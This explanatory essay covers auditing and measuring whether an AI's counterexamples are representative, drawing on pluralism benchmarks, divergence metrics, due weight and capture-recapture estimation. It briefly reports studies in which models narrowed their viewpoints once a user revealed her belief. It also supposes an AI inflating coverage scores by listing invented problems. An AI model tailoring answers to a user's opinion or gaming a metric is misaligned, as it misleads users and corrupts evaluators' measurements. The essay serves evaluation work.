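An auditor can learn little from one answer about how an AI chooses counterexamples. If the AI cites the accountancy firm, it may have looked for the worst failure or picked that firm by chance. The auditor can distinguish between these by checking a random sample of the AI's answers to questions that have a complete list of cases.

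To test whether counterexamples are typical, a reviewer can rank the failures behind each answer from mildest to most serious and note whether the AI's counterexample comes from the more serious half. Across 20 answers, an AI that ignores seriousness should pick from that half about 10 times, and has only about a 2% chance of doing so 15 or more times. A high count isn't a fault if the AI told readers it was showing the strongest case it had found, so the reviewer has to compare each choice with the selection rule the AI stated.

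She tests for proportion by comparing the share of failures among the AI's examples with the share in each list. If half the examples are failures whether the list's real failure rate is 5% or 30%, the AI is pairing cases by habit.

Such an audit covers only questions with good lists, and the AI may choose differently where records are poor. The auditor should also repeat some questions with the user's opinion added. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer of the views people had expressed when a user revealed her belief. An AI could therefore pass an audit of neutral questions and still give one-sided examples to a manager who says she is sure the four-day week will work.

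### Coverage of the main kinds

Tests of whether answers cover a range of opinions could also be adapted to cases. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans to answer a selection from 60 questions about values and politics. People wrote down their own view, voted on other people's and rated how well answers from eight models represented theirs. The researchers put people who voted alike into groups, and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members gave an answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. They call the full set of reasonable viewpoints on a question the Overton window, and define

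$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{viewpoints the answer covers}}{\text{all viewpoints in the window}}$$

They found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two of them, support for stricter laws (held by 61% of people) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it would raise the score to 0.66.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score was still only 0.69. On the weighted version, an answer that covered just the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored below that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that noisier ratings in large groups may partly explain this.

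The same formula works for the 12 failures, with kinds of failure in place of viewpoints. An answer that mentions only a call centre covers one of three kinds and scores 0.33, or 0.17 (2/12) when weighted. One that mentions only a firm with a backlog also scores 0.33, but 0.75 (9/12) when weighted.

An AI could raise its coverage by listing every problem it can imagine. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with *validity*, the share of an answer's views that are in the reference set. If the AI names backlogs, lost customers and two problems that no firm had, its coverage is 2/3 but its validity is 2/4. The paper also points out that the score depends on who supplied the reference set. Managers asked why four-day weeks fail might mention lost orders, while their staff might mention exhaustion.

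Coverage scores also favor longer answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the score from Poole-Dayan and colleagues always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though longer answers are harder to read and one group's perspective may put off another group. A developer could fix the number of counterexamples, then choose the set of that size with the best coverage.

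Full coverage doesn't make an answer proportionate. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), which compares book reviews by people and by models, measures the two separately. For proportions, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

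A divergence of 0 means the shares match, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. The real shares of the three kinds of failure are 9, 2 and 1 out of 12. Showing one failure of each kind gives a divergence of 0.14. Showing three firms with backlogs also gives 0.14 but covers only one kind. A developer who looked only at the divergence would rate the two answers equally, although the second includes no failure relevant to the call centre manager.

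Surveys are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. Its ranking of the models was close to the human one, but its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, barely better than the 0.70 they got by averaging the same person's other ratings. It also overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage, giving 0.33 when people's ratings gave 0.23. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to present more viewpoints, changes the judge's instructions to suit such answers and treats this as a separate setting from the original benchmark. Scores from different judges or instructions therefore aren't directly comparable.

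All these benchmarks count opinions or topics. An answer could cover the view that four-day weeks hurt output by writing "critics worry about lost output", without describing a single firm. To adapt one of these benchmarks to counterexamples, a developer would have to build the reference set from recorded failures and give credit only for cases the AI can source.

### Due weight

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, articles should represent the significant views found in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, and editors may leave out the views of tiny minorities. Koehler quotes the BBC Trust and the American broadcaster NPR, which similarly want journalists to make clear where the weight of evidence lies.

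An AI can apply the rule with a set of reliable sources and doesn't need a list of every firm. The rule also forbids automatically pairing examples with counterexamples.

But sources may cover some results out of proportion to how often they occur. Suppose that half of the 28 successful firms publish their results, and so do two of the 12 that failed. A proportionate summary of the published results would show seven successes for every failure, a success rate of 88% when the actual rate is 70%. Due weight works better with expert reviews that have looked for unpublished results than with press releases.

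Due weight permits leaving out tiny minorities, which also works better for views than for cases. A medical answer, for example, should still mention a rare penicillin allergy. An AI could use due weight to decide how much space to give exceptions, and a separate rule based on potential harm to decide which ones it must include.

### When nobody has a list of all the cases

No one keeps a list of every firm that has tried a four-day week. The best substitute is a list made before the results were known, such as the firms that signed up for a trial. It includes failures that nobody publicised, and a program such as MMD-critic can choose cases from it. However, it represents only firms willing to join a trial, and these may be keener or better run than most.

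Some of those firms will stop answering questions. Suppose 40 signed up, 28 report success, 4 report failure and 8 don't reply. The success rate among those that replied is 28 out of 32, or 88%. The rate among all 40 could be from 70%, if the 8 failed, to 90%, if they succeeded. The AI should give that range, because firms that failed may be less likely to reply.

Without such a list, two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many failures both have missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If one search finds eight failed trials, another finds six, and four appear in both, the estimated total is

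$$\frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12$$

Together the searches found ten failures, so about two are probably missing. This estimate assumes that a failure found in one search is no more likely to be found in the other. If both searches rely on the same newspapers, all six of the second search's failures might be among the first eight. The estimated total would then be eight, and the AI would wrongly conclude that it had found them all. It should therefore use sources as different as possible, such as news reports and interviews with staff, and treat the estimated total as a minimum.

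If the AI can do none of this, it should say that it has no total and choose counterexamples that cover different kinds of failure, which doesn't require knowing how common each kind is. If it has room for two, it could describe the call centre and a firm with a backlog, and explain that it chose them because they failed for different reasons.
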